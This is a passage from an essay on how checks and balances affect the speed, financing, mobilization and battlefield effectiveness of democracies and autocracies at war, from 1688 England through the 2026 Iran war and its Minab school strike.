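Reiter, in Ball and colleagues, cites a 2004 study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Michael Koch and Randolph Siverson that found crises involving democracies were significantly shorter than others. This counts against the claim that checks slow everything down, but the length of a crisis is a poor measure of how fast a government decides. It also depends on the opponent, and leaders who choose disputes they can easily win should settle them sooner.

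Individual decisions are more informative. In September 1939, Winston Churchill, then Britain's navy minister, proposed laying mines in Norwegian waters to stop ships carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. The cabinet hesitated for more than six months, largely because Norway was neutral. After it agreed, the French government refused to accept a related plan to mine the Rhine, which delayed the operation by another three days. British ships laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day.

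Slowness also helped save the Allies from a much worse plan. In February 1940 British and French leaders agreed to send troops across Norway and Sweden to help Finland against the Soviet Union, which could have left them fighting Germany and the Soviet Union at once. Norway and Sweden refused passage, and Finland made peace in March before the expedition sailed.

Days mattered after the German breakthrough in May 1940. Desch counts the fall of France against the democracies because Germany had no advantage in resources. But parliaments had little to do with the worst delays, and an autocracy with the same generals could also have lost. Orders from the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, could take two days to reach the front. His replacement, Maxime Weygand, shelved Gamelin's plan for a counterattack and lost about three days before adopting a similar one.

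American entry into the Second World War shows more clearly how needing legislative approval can delay a leader's plans and put them at risk. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to help Britain well before Congress would let him. His Lend-Lease bill, which allowed him to supply Britain without immediate payment, took two months to pass in early 1941. That August, the House voted 203 to 202 to extend draftees' service beyond twelve months. One more vote against would have defeated the bill, and the first draftees would have started going home when their terms ended that autumn, shortly before Pearl Harbor.

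Roosevelt could not have sent a large army to Europe in 1940 even if Congress had not constrained him, because the United States had fewer than 200,000 soldiers when the war began. American troops landed in North Africa in November 1942, eleven months after Congress declared war. Congress was also partly responsible for that delay, because in the 1930s it had decided how large an army to fund.

### Escaping delay by suspending checks

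Democracies often avoid these delays by handing the decision to the executive. On August 24, 1939, Parliament passed an emergency act in a single day that let the British government make defense regulations without a new law each time. In May 1940, it extended that power to people's labor and property, again in a single day. But Parliament could still correct mistakes by bringing down the government. Two weeks before the May extension, Neville Chamberlain had lost so much support in a debate on the defeat in Norway that he resigned.

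The American system is weaker at correcting a decision to use force. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last did in 1942. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress authorizes the operation. Presidents have found ways around the deadline. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations in Libya after the deadline had passed, arguing that they were too limited to count as "hostilities."

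The War Powers Resolution also let Congress order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision on another law almost certainly made that provision invalid. Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, short of the two-thirds required.

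In veto-player theory, checks on power make the status quo harder to change. If a US president needs permission from Congress to start a war, a majority against it in either house can prevent it. But once a president has started a war alone, ending it requires approval, and 34 senators can block that by sustaining the president's veto. Suspending the check on starting a war can therefore leave in place checks that make the war harder to end.

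Congress is also slow to take back authority it has granted. It authorized war with Iraq in October 2002, after about ten days of consideration, and did not repeal the authorization until December 2025. In 2020, the first Trump administration cited it as part of its legal case for killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of delegation, because an American president can order their use without anyone else's consent. A missile launched from Russia would arrive in about half an hour. After officers had detected and confirmed an attack, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide, which is too little time for a legislature to debate. But acting quickly on a false warning would be catastrophic. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into them. Officers checked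 other sensors, which showed no attack, and recognized the error within minutes.

Governments can make waiting less dangerous by building forces that would survive a first strike. Submarines at sea allow a president to retaliate hours later, which weakens the case for a ten-minute decision. The case is weaker still when no attack is under way, yet the president alone can also order the first use of nuclear weapons. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring a declaration of war before such an order. Opponents reply that allies who rely on American protection would trust it less.

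### When everything waits for one person

A leader who decides alone does not need others to agree, but subordinates may be unable to act until that leader decides. On the night before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet commanders wanted to bring their troops to full readiness. After midnight, Stalin approved an alert that included a warning not to respond to provocations, and many units did not receive it until the Germans were already attacking. Moscow sent its first order to fight back about four hours after the invasion began, and that order still barred ground troops from crossing the border.

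Germany also lost time waiting for its leader's decision on June 6, 1944, when the Allies landed in Normandy. Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, wanted to send two armored divisions from the reserve toward the coast before dawn, but only Hitler could release them. Hitler was asleep, and permission came in the afternoon, a longer wait than Congress needed to vote for war in 1941. Germany gained nothing from the delay, though the tanks might not have stopped the landing anyway, given Allied control of the air.

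Autocrats can be slow to correct mistakes too. In September 2022 *The New York Times* reported, citing American officials, that Vladimir Putin had refused his commanders' requests to withdraw from the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Russia announced the withdrawal in November. But an autocrat who accepts that a plan has failed can change course quickly. Earlier that year, Russia had abandoned its attack on Kyiv within about five weeks, without a vote or public debate.

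### Maven and the Minab school strike

In the 2026 war with Iran, software shortened the time between choosing a target and striking it. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack it and with which weapons. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that this reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

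On the first day of the war, February 28, a strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that a United Nations investigation counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, though some other counts are higher. President Trump said on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran." The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By mid-March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026).

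Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people, while many early critics had blamed AI. The sources said the site was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Maven's AI served mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

Later disclosures support much of this account. In a letter of July 13, 2026, 25 U.S. senators cited reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool not connected to the main targeting database. A letter from one of those senators, Tim Kaine, adds that the military kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine 2026).

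Sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had also bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for "expediency," as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. The UN investigators rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the neighboring base had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes their finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack." That finding is compatible with the reports of old intelligence, since forces can aim at a building they wrongly believe is military.

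The strongest evidence points to a human error that stayed in a database for years and to commanders who ignored warnings about it. AI's contribution is less certain. It may mainly have sped up targeting, because operators have very little time to review each target when software produces so many, as the former American official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor. But the school was a fixed building, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Checking the building in those weeks would have carried almost no risk of losing the target, unlike checking a launcher that might drive away. The military took a risk with the school that makes sense only for fleeting targets.

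Software could also make checking faster. The Decoder describes a proposal to automatically check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That might have flagged the school, though commanders overrode the warnings that the existing system produced.

Fast strikes did not bring a quick victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list, but the war went on. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

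Correcting mistakes has been far slower than carrying out the strikes. Within a week, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Normally, the Defense Intelligence Agency would then review all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to. One of Cohen's sources said senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims and its director later lost his job. But an American official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced the usual review.

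In April, the independent investigator submitted a report to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, though other commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from it. The official said the report needed more work because the failures went back years. The senators demanded the full investigation by July 20, and Kaine asked who still had to sign off on it.

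*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished Minab school report until after the midterm elections. Republicans suffered defeats in the November 3 elections, and Trump has acknowledged that the war was probably one reason. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

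## Borrowing, taxing and mobilizing for wars and long rivalries

Veto players slow a decision to go to war, but they can also help the government borrow for it, because lenders are more willing to trust a borrower who cannot cancel the debt alone. *Central Banks at War* (Poast 2015) cites a finding that 93 percent of states have borrowed to pay for a war.

### Why a king's promise was expensive

A lender who can safely earn 4 percent a year will want more from a king who might not pay. If the lender sees a 5 percent chance each year that the king will repudiate the whole debt, the interest rate r has to satisfy:

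0.95 × (1 + r) = 1.04

The answer is about 9.5 percent. A higher rate also gives the king more to gain by defaulting, so lenders may prefer to lend small sums for short periods or not to lend at all.

England's Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I forced London to lend him almost £100,000 for a year at 10 percent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal. Charles I later cut the rate to 8 percent and paid nothing until 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

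North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 largely solved this problem. Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II, took firm control of taxation and began auditing the Crown's spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and he needed the consent of Parliament, where lenders were now represented, to change the terms of a loan. The government also began setting aside a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 it invited the subscribers to a large loan to form the Bank of England, which handled the government's borrowing and could withhold funds if the government stopped paying its debts.

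North and Weingast's figures show how quickly borrowing grew:

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Rate on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | Short-term loans only, at 6–30% |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5.0% (1721) |
| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3.0% (1739) |

England's first long-term government loans, in 1693, carried 14 percent interest. Government debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income in 1688 to about 40 percent in 1697. North and Weingast think England could not have beaten France without this borrowing.

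France had roughly three times Britain's population in the early eighteenth century, but its government defaulted in 1715, 1759 and 1770, according to Stasavage's *Credible Commitment*. The British government borrowed at 3 or 4 percent and French kings at 6 percent or more, according to a book review in MR Online. A treasury with £3 million a year for interest can carry £100 million of debt at 3 percent, but only £50 million at 6 percent.

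Cheap credit also lets a government spread the cost of a war over many years, which economists call tax smoothing. This reduces the total economic damage from taxes, because the damage grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. Suppose a government spends 10 percent of national income in each of eight years of peace and 40 percent in each of two years of war. If it raises taxes to match its spending each year, the damage is proportional to 8 × 10² + 2 × 40², or 4,000. If it borrows during the war and taxes 16 percent every year, the damage is proportional to 10 × 16², or 2,560, which is 36 percent less. The calculation leaves out interest, and the saving shrinks as interest rates rise.

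Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that larger loans and smoother taxes give liberal states a significant advantage in long rivalries. They apply the argument to Britain and France from 1688 to 1815 and to the Cold War. In a popular version, they go further and claim that the liberal state wins every protracted fight with an authoritarian one.

That claim is too strong. Only a handful of rivalries since the sixteenth century clearly fit it, and starting earlier would add a counterexample, Sparta's defeat of Athens. Good credit does not guarantee survival either. The Dutch Republic's interest rates were among the lowest in Europe for most of the eighteenth century, but a French army overran it in the winter of 1794–95.

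### Later criticism of the 1688 story

Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the new constitution came into force, partly because of wars and instability. If lenders trusted the constitution, rates should have fallen soon after it took effect. British debt per person also remained below the Dutch level until around 1780.

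The historian Stephan Epstein thought England was only catching up with the Continent. In the early 1690s the English Crown, which answered to Parliament, was paying 10 percent on short-term loans, while the absolute monarchies of France and Habsburg Austria could borrow at 5 percent and 5 or 6 percent respectively. Rates in London had also been falling since long before the revolution of 1688. *Financial Developments in London* finds from the city government's records that its borrowing costs fell by 3.5 percentage points during the seventeenth century, much as rates did elsewhere in Europe. Temin and Voth (2008) report that none of the revisionists found a break in private interest rates either.

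Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are only part of the evidence. Lenders deal with an untrustworthy king mainly by refusing to lend, so growing trust should mostly increase the amount he can borrow. England had no funded long-term debt until 1693, but had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Rates also fell soon after 1693 if one separates long-term from short-term loans. The long-term rate fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699, and the short-term rate from 10 percent to between 7 and 9. Cox accepts that Britain took another generation to match the lowest rates paid by borrowers on the Continent.

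Cox also argues that members of Parliament became willing to vote for much higher taxes because they could stop the money if William III misused it. This is a different mechanism, and it makes the checks on the king even more important. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but Parliament at first granted William the customs duties for only six months. Cox estimates that the share of royal income Parliament could cut off rose from 7 percent to 69 percent, counting income for less the longer Parliament had to wait to stop it. By 1700 tax receipts were three times their average before the revolution.

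Stasavage adds that veto players protect lenders only if they have a reason to. After 1688, most members of both houses of Parliament were landowners, who would have to pay the taxes that serviced the debt. Lenders relied on the Whig party, in which landowners backed the financiers on debt in return for support on religion, foreign policy and the succession. When the Tories took over the ministry and won a landslide in 1710, Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent in about four months, and the government had to pay more to borrow. Stasavage estimates that rates were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did.

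The French case supports this. After Louis XIV died, several ministers proposed calling the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. The duke of Saint-Simon favored the idea because he expected the deputies to repudiate the king's debts. Most deputies would have come from the provinces, while the lenders were financiers in Paris, so a new check on the Crown could have made default more likely.

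France also tried a national bank, founded in 1716 by the Scottish financier John Law, but it had no parliament behind it and needed only royal approval to issue notes. It printed far too many, prices in Paris rose by 70 percent in about a year, and the bank failed. Poast gives central banks the key role in wartime borrowing, but a bank that the ruler can command offers lenders little protection.

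Few people in England could vote in the 1690s, so none of this is evidence for democracy in the modern sense. The history of credit is much better evidence for the benefits of checks on rulers than for the benefits of elections. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) notes that some scholars think merchant oligarchies had the best access to loans in earlier centuries. The analysis on the blog Broadstreet found that regular budgets were associated with success in war, but wider voting rights were not.

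### Borrowing by modern governments

Early studies of borrowing in recent decades found no democratic advantage. Among eighty developing countries from 1971 to 1997, democracies rescheduled their debts more often than autocracies and paid about the same interest. In a blog post on this research, Kalyanpur says that Schultz and Weingast's theory assumes creditors are domestic. Many modern creditors are foreigners, who cannot vote a defaulting government out.

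Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, point out that such studies cover only countries that managed to enter the market. Counting each country once for every year from 1987 to 2003, they found that Moody's or Standard and Poor's, the two main credit rating agencies, had rated 67 percent of the democratic cases but only 17 percent of the autocratic ones. Democracies also received better ratings, even after the researchers allowed for this selection and for the possibility that democracy makes countries richer.

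The autocracies that had credit ratings were mostly oil-rich kingdoms, such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, or stable regimes in large emerging markets, including China. Since China can borrow, democracies' average advantage over autocracies that cannot is a poor guide to a rivalry with China.

Veto players can also damage a country's credit. In 2011 Standard and Poor's downgraded the United States after a Democratic president and a Republican House fought for months over the debt limit. Easy credit has its own dangers. Oatley argues that the United States paid for its military buildups in the late 1960s, the 1980s and the 2000s by borrowing cheaply from the rest of the world, and that a financial crisis followed each one. *Ferguson's Law* (2025), a Hoover Institution working paper, proposes that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defense risks losing its position.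 US spending on debt service rose above defense spending in 2024.

### The winning-coalition model of war effort

A leader who can raise money may still prefer not to spend it on the war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith explained in a 1999 article why democratic leaders should put more of it into winning. Every leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps the leader in office. The leader can give them private rewards, such as money and contracts, or try to give them a victory. Supporters must divide the private rewards but can all enjoy the same victory.

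A hypothetical leader has 40 units of money to spare. Spending them on the war would raise the chance of victory from 50 to 70 percent. If victory is worth 10 units to each supporter, each gains 0.2 × 10, or 2 units, on average, however many supporters there are.

| Size of coalition | Gain per supporter from war spending | Gain per supporter from private rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
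| 1,000 | 2 | 0.04 |

With ten supporters, the leader does better by handing out the money. With a thousand, the leader should spend it on the war. In general, war spending is the better choice if:

increase in chance of victory × value of victory > money ÷ size of coalition

The model does not require elected leaders to be more patriotic than autocrats. It also implies that an autocracy may try as hard as any democracy when defeat would be disastrous for the leader's supporters. If the ten supporters expect to be killed after a defeat, victory might be worth 30 units to each of them. War spending then gives each one 6 units, compared with 4 from private rewards.

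*Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* (Goldsmith 2007) found, as the model predicts, that democracies spend a smaller share of their income on defense than other states in peacetime and keep fewer soldiers for their size, but make a greater effort in war. The reason is less clear. Goldsmith found little evidence that wide participation or large winning coalitions had the predicted effects, and credits competition for office instead. States with stronger limits on the executive did make a greater effort in war. This result favors checks, and is one of the few in the literature that considers them separately.

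Von Hagen Jamar (2017) found a similar flexibility in the nineteenth century. Democracies matched their military spending to the foreign threat they faced, while autocracies responded less to changes in it. But a larger wartime increase does not necessarily produce a stronger army. A democracy that raises military spending from 2 to 10 percent of its income increases it more than an autocracy that goes from 6 to 10, but the autocracy starts the war with more weapons. This may be why Reiter and Stam found a democratic advantage in war but rejected the idea that it comes from extracting more resources.

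The simple example also leaves out the political harm that mobilizing can do to a leader, the subject of a 2017 article on democracies and dictatorships by the political scientist Jeff Carter. If the leader raises the 40 units through a tax of 3 units on each supporter, the supporters lose more than the 2 they gain from a better chance of victory. An elected leader has trouble avoiding this because the coalition includes so many of the taxpayers. An autocrat can tax and conscript people outside the coalition, so that ten supporters gain 2 units each and pay nothing. Either kind of leader can therefore mobilize more, depending on who bears the burden.

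### Consent to conscription and war taxes

Democracies have sometimes refused to compel people to fight. Australian voters rejected conscription for overseas service in referendums in 1916 and 1917, and Australia sent only volunteers to the First World War. Britain began conscription in 1916, after relying on volunteers for a year and a half, but never enforced it in Ireland. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) that people accept such demands more readily when they trust the government and believe that others are doing their share.

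Taxing the rich is one way to persuade people that the burden is fair. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that mass conscription created a demand to "conscript" wealth as well. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. In the Second World War, governments needed ordinary earners' money too. The number of Americans paying federal income tax grew from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945.

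Britain went further than the United States in directing its people's work. In December 1941 Parliament allowed the government to conscript unmarried women in their twenties. A democracy can evidently compel people on a very large scale if their representatives agree.

A foreign threat does not always produce that agreement. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (Galindo-Silva 2020) compares two invasions of Mexico. When Spanish troops landed in 1829, the factions paused their quarrels, and Congress gave the president emergency powers that he used to create the country's first national income tax. During the American invasion of 1846–48, rival units of the National Guard fought each other in Mexico City. The government tried to raise money from Church property instead of new taxes, because people did not trust it to spend tax money properly.

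### Soviet mobilization from 1941 to 1945

The Soviet war effort is the best case for the view that autocracies mobilize more effectively. Germany occupied much of the Soviet Union's best farmland and industry in 1941. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Soviet economy shrank by about a third between 1940 and 1942, while the share of it devoted to the war rose from 17 to 61 percent. Britain's share peaked at about 55 percent and America's at about 45. The Soviet figure is more remarkable than the gap suggests because prewar income per person was only about a third of Britain's, so the state could take much less before people went hungry.

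The Soviet government relied heavily on compulsion. Four days after the German invasion, it authorized compulsory overtime and cancelled holidays. In December 1941 it made leaving a war factory job without permission a form of desertion, punishable by five to eight years in a camp. Two months later it gave itself the power to draft city residents for work. Officials moved about 1,500 factories east in the second half of 1941. In 1942 the Soviet Union built around 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, more than twice as many as Germany, with less than half as much steel.

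This left civilians hungry and exhausted. The state took grain from collective farms and gave most peasants no ration cards, so they had to live on what they could grow. An elected government would probably have struggled to impose such conditions, though no democracy that large and poor has faced a comparable invasion.

Autocracy alone does not explain the Soviet achievement. Tsarist Russia was also an autocracy, but in the First World War it could not get enough food from the peasants to the cities, and bread shortages helped start the revolution that overthrew the tsar in 1917. Stalin had a party and a police force that reached into the factories, and collective farms that could not easily hold back their grain. He also had foreign help. Harrison estimates that Allied supplies added roughly a tenth to Soviet resources in 1943 and 1944. And the Germans were murdering and starving people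 in the territory they occupied, which gave even those who hated Stalin a reason to want Germany defeated.

### The Cold War

A country fighting for survival benefits from making the greatest possible effort for a few years, but sustaining that effort through a forty-year rivalry can ruin the economy that has to support it. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned that constant danger might turn countries into "garrison states", run by specialists in violence.

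Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that the United States did not become a garrison state because American resistance to state power limited what the government could demand. Congress never passed the universal military training that Harry Truman wanted, and instead kept a selective draft, which ended in 1973. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies and did not try to plan industry as a whole. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, Friedberg thinks the United States might otherwise have adopted excessive centralization, higher taxes and economic controls.

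American defense spending reached about 14 percent of national income during the Korean War, then fell to around 9 percent in the 1960s and 5 percent in the late 1970s. It rose to about 6 percent in the 1980s. The CIA estimated the Soviet share at 15 to 17 percent in that decade, and some critics thought it was higher. The Soviet government published a much lower figure until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77 billion rubles, almost four times the official number for the year before.

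A country with a smaller economy must spend a larger share of its income to match its rival's military spending. A country with half its rival's income must spend 12 percent on its military to match a rival that spends 6 percent. If investing the extra 6 points instead would have raised growth by one percentage point a year, its economy would have been almost 50 percent larger after forty years than without that investment.

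The two governments also borrowed differently. The Soviet state pressed workers hard to buy its bonds until 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev ended the mass subscriptions and postponed repayment of the existing bonds for twenty years. During the 1980s, American government debt held by the public rose from about 25 to 40 percent of national income, and investors bought it voluntarily. Schultz and Weingast's theory predicts this pattern.

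But the United States would probably have had the advantage under many different constitutions. Its economy was about twice the size of the Soviet Union's, and its main allies included Japan, West Germany, Britain and France. Gat's argument about American size applies here as much as to the world wars. The defense burden alone cannot explain the Soviet decline either, because the economy grew quickly in the 1950s under a heavy burden. Central planning was bad at introducing new technology, and the price of oil, a major Soviet export, collapsed in 1986.

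Friedberg's argument has a further limit, because the political tradition he describes is American and not common to all democracies. Britain conscripted men until 1960 and ran large nationalized industries without becoming a garrison state. Friedberg's argument is still useful for judging checks on power because he shows how they might help by preventing a government from taking too much, whereas the other theories in this section are about how checks help it raise more resources.

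A party-run autocracy can also learn not to overspend on defense. According to *Paying the Defense Bill* (2023), Chinese leaders studied the Soviet collapse closely and are wary of overspending. Even by high estimates, China has spent a relatively small share of its wealth on its armed forces since the early 1990s. That leaves it more money for civilian industry and compute, and means Washington cannot count on Beijing to exhaust itself as Moscow did.

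### Russia, Ukraine and Europe since 2022

Vladimir Putin has compelled far fewer people to fight than Stalin did. In September 2022 he ordered a call-up of 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. The government then switched to paying volunteers, and by early 2026 Putin had not ordered another mass call-up. In July 2024 Moscow's city government offered recruits up to 5.2 million rubles for their first year, about $60,000 at the time and roughly five times the average Russian wage. Officials reported about 450,000 new contracts in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. Putin evidently thinks that conscripting people for the war could be politically risky, even without competitive elections.

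Ukraine has relied much more on compulsion, because it has far fewer people and is fighting for its survival. It declared a general mobilization on the first day of the invasion and barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. But politics also slowed its mobilization. Parliament voted in May 2023 to lower the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25, and President Volodymyr Zelensky did not sign the bill until April 2024. In January 2026 the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for two million men who had avoided registration or service. Ukraine has also postponed national elections under martial law, which makes it an imperfect test of how constrained democracies mobilize.

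The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military spending in 2024 was 34 percent of national income in Ukraine and 7.1 percent in Russia. Ukraine could afford this only because foreign governments covered much of its civilian budget.

Russia has raised the money at home, through expensive borrowing and higher taxes. Its central bank's main interest rate reached 21 percent in October 2024 and was still 16 percent at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the government raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 percent. The government can also make banks lend. Craig Kennedy, a researcher at Harvard's Davis Center, estimated in January 2025 that banks had lent $210 billion to $250 billion to military contractors on terms set by the state, outside the official defense budget. An autocracy may thus be able to force banks to make loans they would otherwise refuse, though the banks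 could need rescuing later if the contractors do not repay.

In December 2025 European Union leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion to support Ukraine in 2026 and 2027. The EU was then paying around 3 percent on its ten-year bonds, and Russia around 14 or 15 percent. Higher Russian inflation explains only part of the difference. This is the credit advantage that Schultz and Weingast describe, although the EU is a union of states with a much larger combined economy than Russia's.

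The same governments were often slow to use their advantage. They reached the December deal only after failing to agree on a loan backed by frozen Russian assets, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would not share its cost. President Biden asked Congress for about $61 billion for Ukraine in October 2023, but Congress did not approve it until April 2024, and Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells in the meantime.

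Europe was slow to produce as many shells as the size of its economy would suggest. The EU's economy is about nine times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, or about four times after adjusting for lower Russian prices. In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within a year, and it delivered about half on time. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million rounds a year, compared with 1.2 million for Europe and the United States together. Russia had kept spare factories and large stocks from the Soviet era, while European companies waited for long-term orders before building new production lines.

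Europe has since narrowed the gap, but it is uncertain by how much. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in November 2025 that the allies were now producing more ammunition than Russia. Three months later Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that Russia had made about 7 million shells, mortar rounds and rockets in 2025, up from 400,000 in 2021. Rutte and the Estonian service may have counted different things, but the Estonian figure makes a comfortable allied lead hard to believe.

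Ukraine responded to the shortage of shells by building drones, which hundreds of small private firms could make from commercial parts. The government reported that the country made more than two million in 2024. These firms' own cities were under attack, which gave them a reason to expand quickly that arms manufacturers elsewhere in Europe lacked.

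## How well the armies of democracies and autocracies fight

An army with plenty of soldiers and shells can use them badly and still win, so a country's win rate can hide large differences in how well its army fights. The standard list counts the Winter War of 1939–40 as a Soviet victory and the Gulf War of 1991 as an American one. But the Soviet Union suffered more than five casualties for each one it inflicted on Finland, while the United States suffered fewer than three for every hundred Iraqi casualties.

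Reiter and Stam think democracies have an advantage here too, because societies that value the individual produce better leaders and soldiers with more initiative. Minkwitz (2005), in *Demokratien und militärische Effektivität*, describes their other reasons. Citizens should fight harder for a government they elected. Democracies should promote officers for ability rather than political obedience or ethnic background. Enemy soldiers should surrender more readily, because they have less to fear from a democracy's prison camps.

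### What the battle records show

In *Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness*, Reiter and Stam (1998) tested these ideas on major battles from 1800 to 1982. They found that democratic armies showed more initiative and better leadership, but that these advantages shrank as wars went on. A plausible reason is that long wars kill many of the trained junior leaders an army starts with and give the enemy time to learn.

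Reiter and Stam took their battles from a database that military historians had built for the U.S. Army. It covers 625 battles in 57 wars, some as early as 1600, and Minkwitz reports that Reiter and Stam cut it to 82 cases because of problems with the data. Democracies won 76 percent of their battles. The historians had also rated the armies' leadership, initiative and morale. Democratic armies did no better than others on morale, which counts against the idea that citizens fight harder for a government they chose.

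Desch doubts that the ratings mean much. When army historians checked 159 entries from eight battles in the first version of the database, they judged 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The compilers revised the database twice, but they concentrated on facts such as casualties. A member of their staff told Desch that the leadership and initiative ratings were the "least looked at and poorest proofed section", because people considered them a matter of judgment.

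Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, answer that random errors make a real effect harder to find and do not create a false one. That is a good defense of the casualty figures, but some of the error in the leadership ratings may not be random. Historians probably rate a general's leadership more highly when they know the general won the battle. If democracies won three quarters of their battles for reasons other than leadership, this bias alone would raise their leaders' ratings.

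Desch also used a retired American general's grades for the great powers' armies in the two world wars and the years between, and found no significant relationship between the grades and democracy scores. He adds that military historians generally name Germany's army in each world war and Israel's from 1948 to 1973 as the twentieth century's best for initiative and leadership. Of these, only Israel's served a democracy, and Desch thinks its soldiers fought well because they believed that defeat would mean death.

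An army's performance can also change greatly while the regime stays the same. The Dupuy Institute's *Military Effectiveness and Cheese-Eating Surrender Monkeys* (2017) discusses the usual example, the French army, which fought on through terrible losses in 1914 but collapsed within weeks in 1940. France was a democracy both times. The institute asks whether this picture is entirely fair to the French. Nearly 60,000 of their soldiers died in the 1940 campaign.

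### Biddle and Long's reversal

Biddle and Long avoided the leadership ratings by counting losses. Their measure was the loss-exchange ratio:

loss-exchange ratio = attacker's casualties ÷ defender's casualties

An attacker that loses 500 soldiers while the defender loses 1,000 has a loss ratio of 0.5. The data come from the same army database, but only from battles since 1900. Removing duplicate entries left 381 battles, of which 223 had enough information to analyze.

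They then added three factors that earlier studies had left out. They measured human capital by years of schooling per person, and relations between soldiers and civilians by which side had suffered more coups in the five years before the war. They used each country's most common religion to measure culture, which they admit is extremely crude.

| Factors in the model | Effect of democracy | Standard error | Variation explained |
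|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, troop numbers and weapons | −0.224 | 0.101 | 4% |
| The same, plus schooling, coups and culture | +0.362 | 0.140 | 42% |
| The same, plus schooling and coups only | −0.107 | 0.123 | 8% |

A negative number means a more democratic attacker lost fewer soldiers for each enemy casualty. In the simplest model, democracy improved fighting performance. With all three additions it significantly worsened performance, and when culture was left out it had no significant effect. Better schooling and fewer coups were both associated with better fighting in the full model. Having more troops than the enemy made no significant difference in any model.

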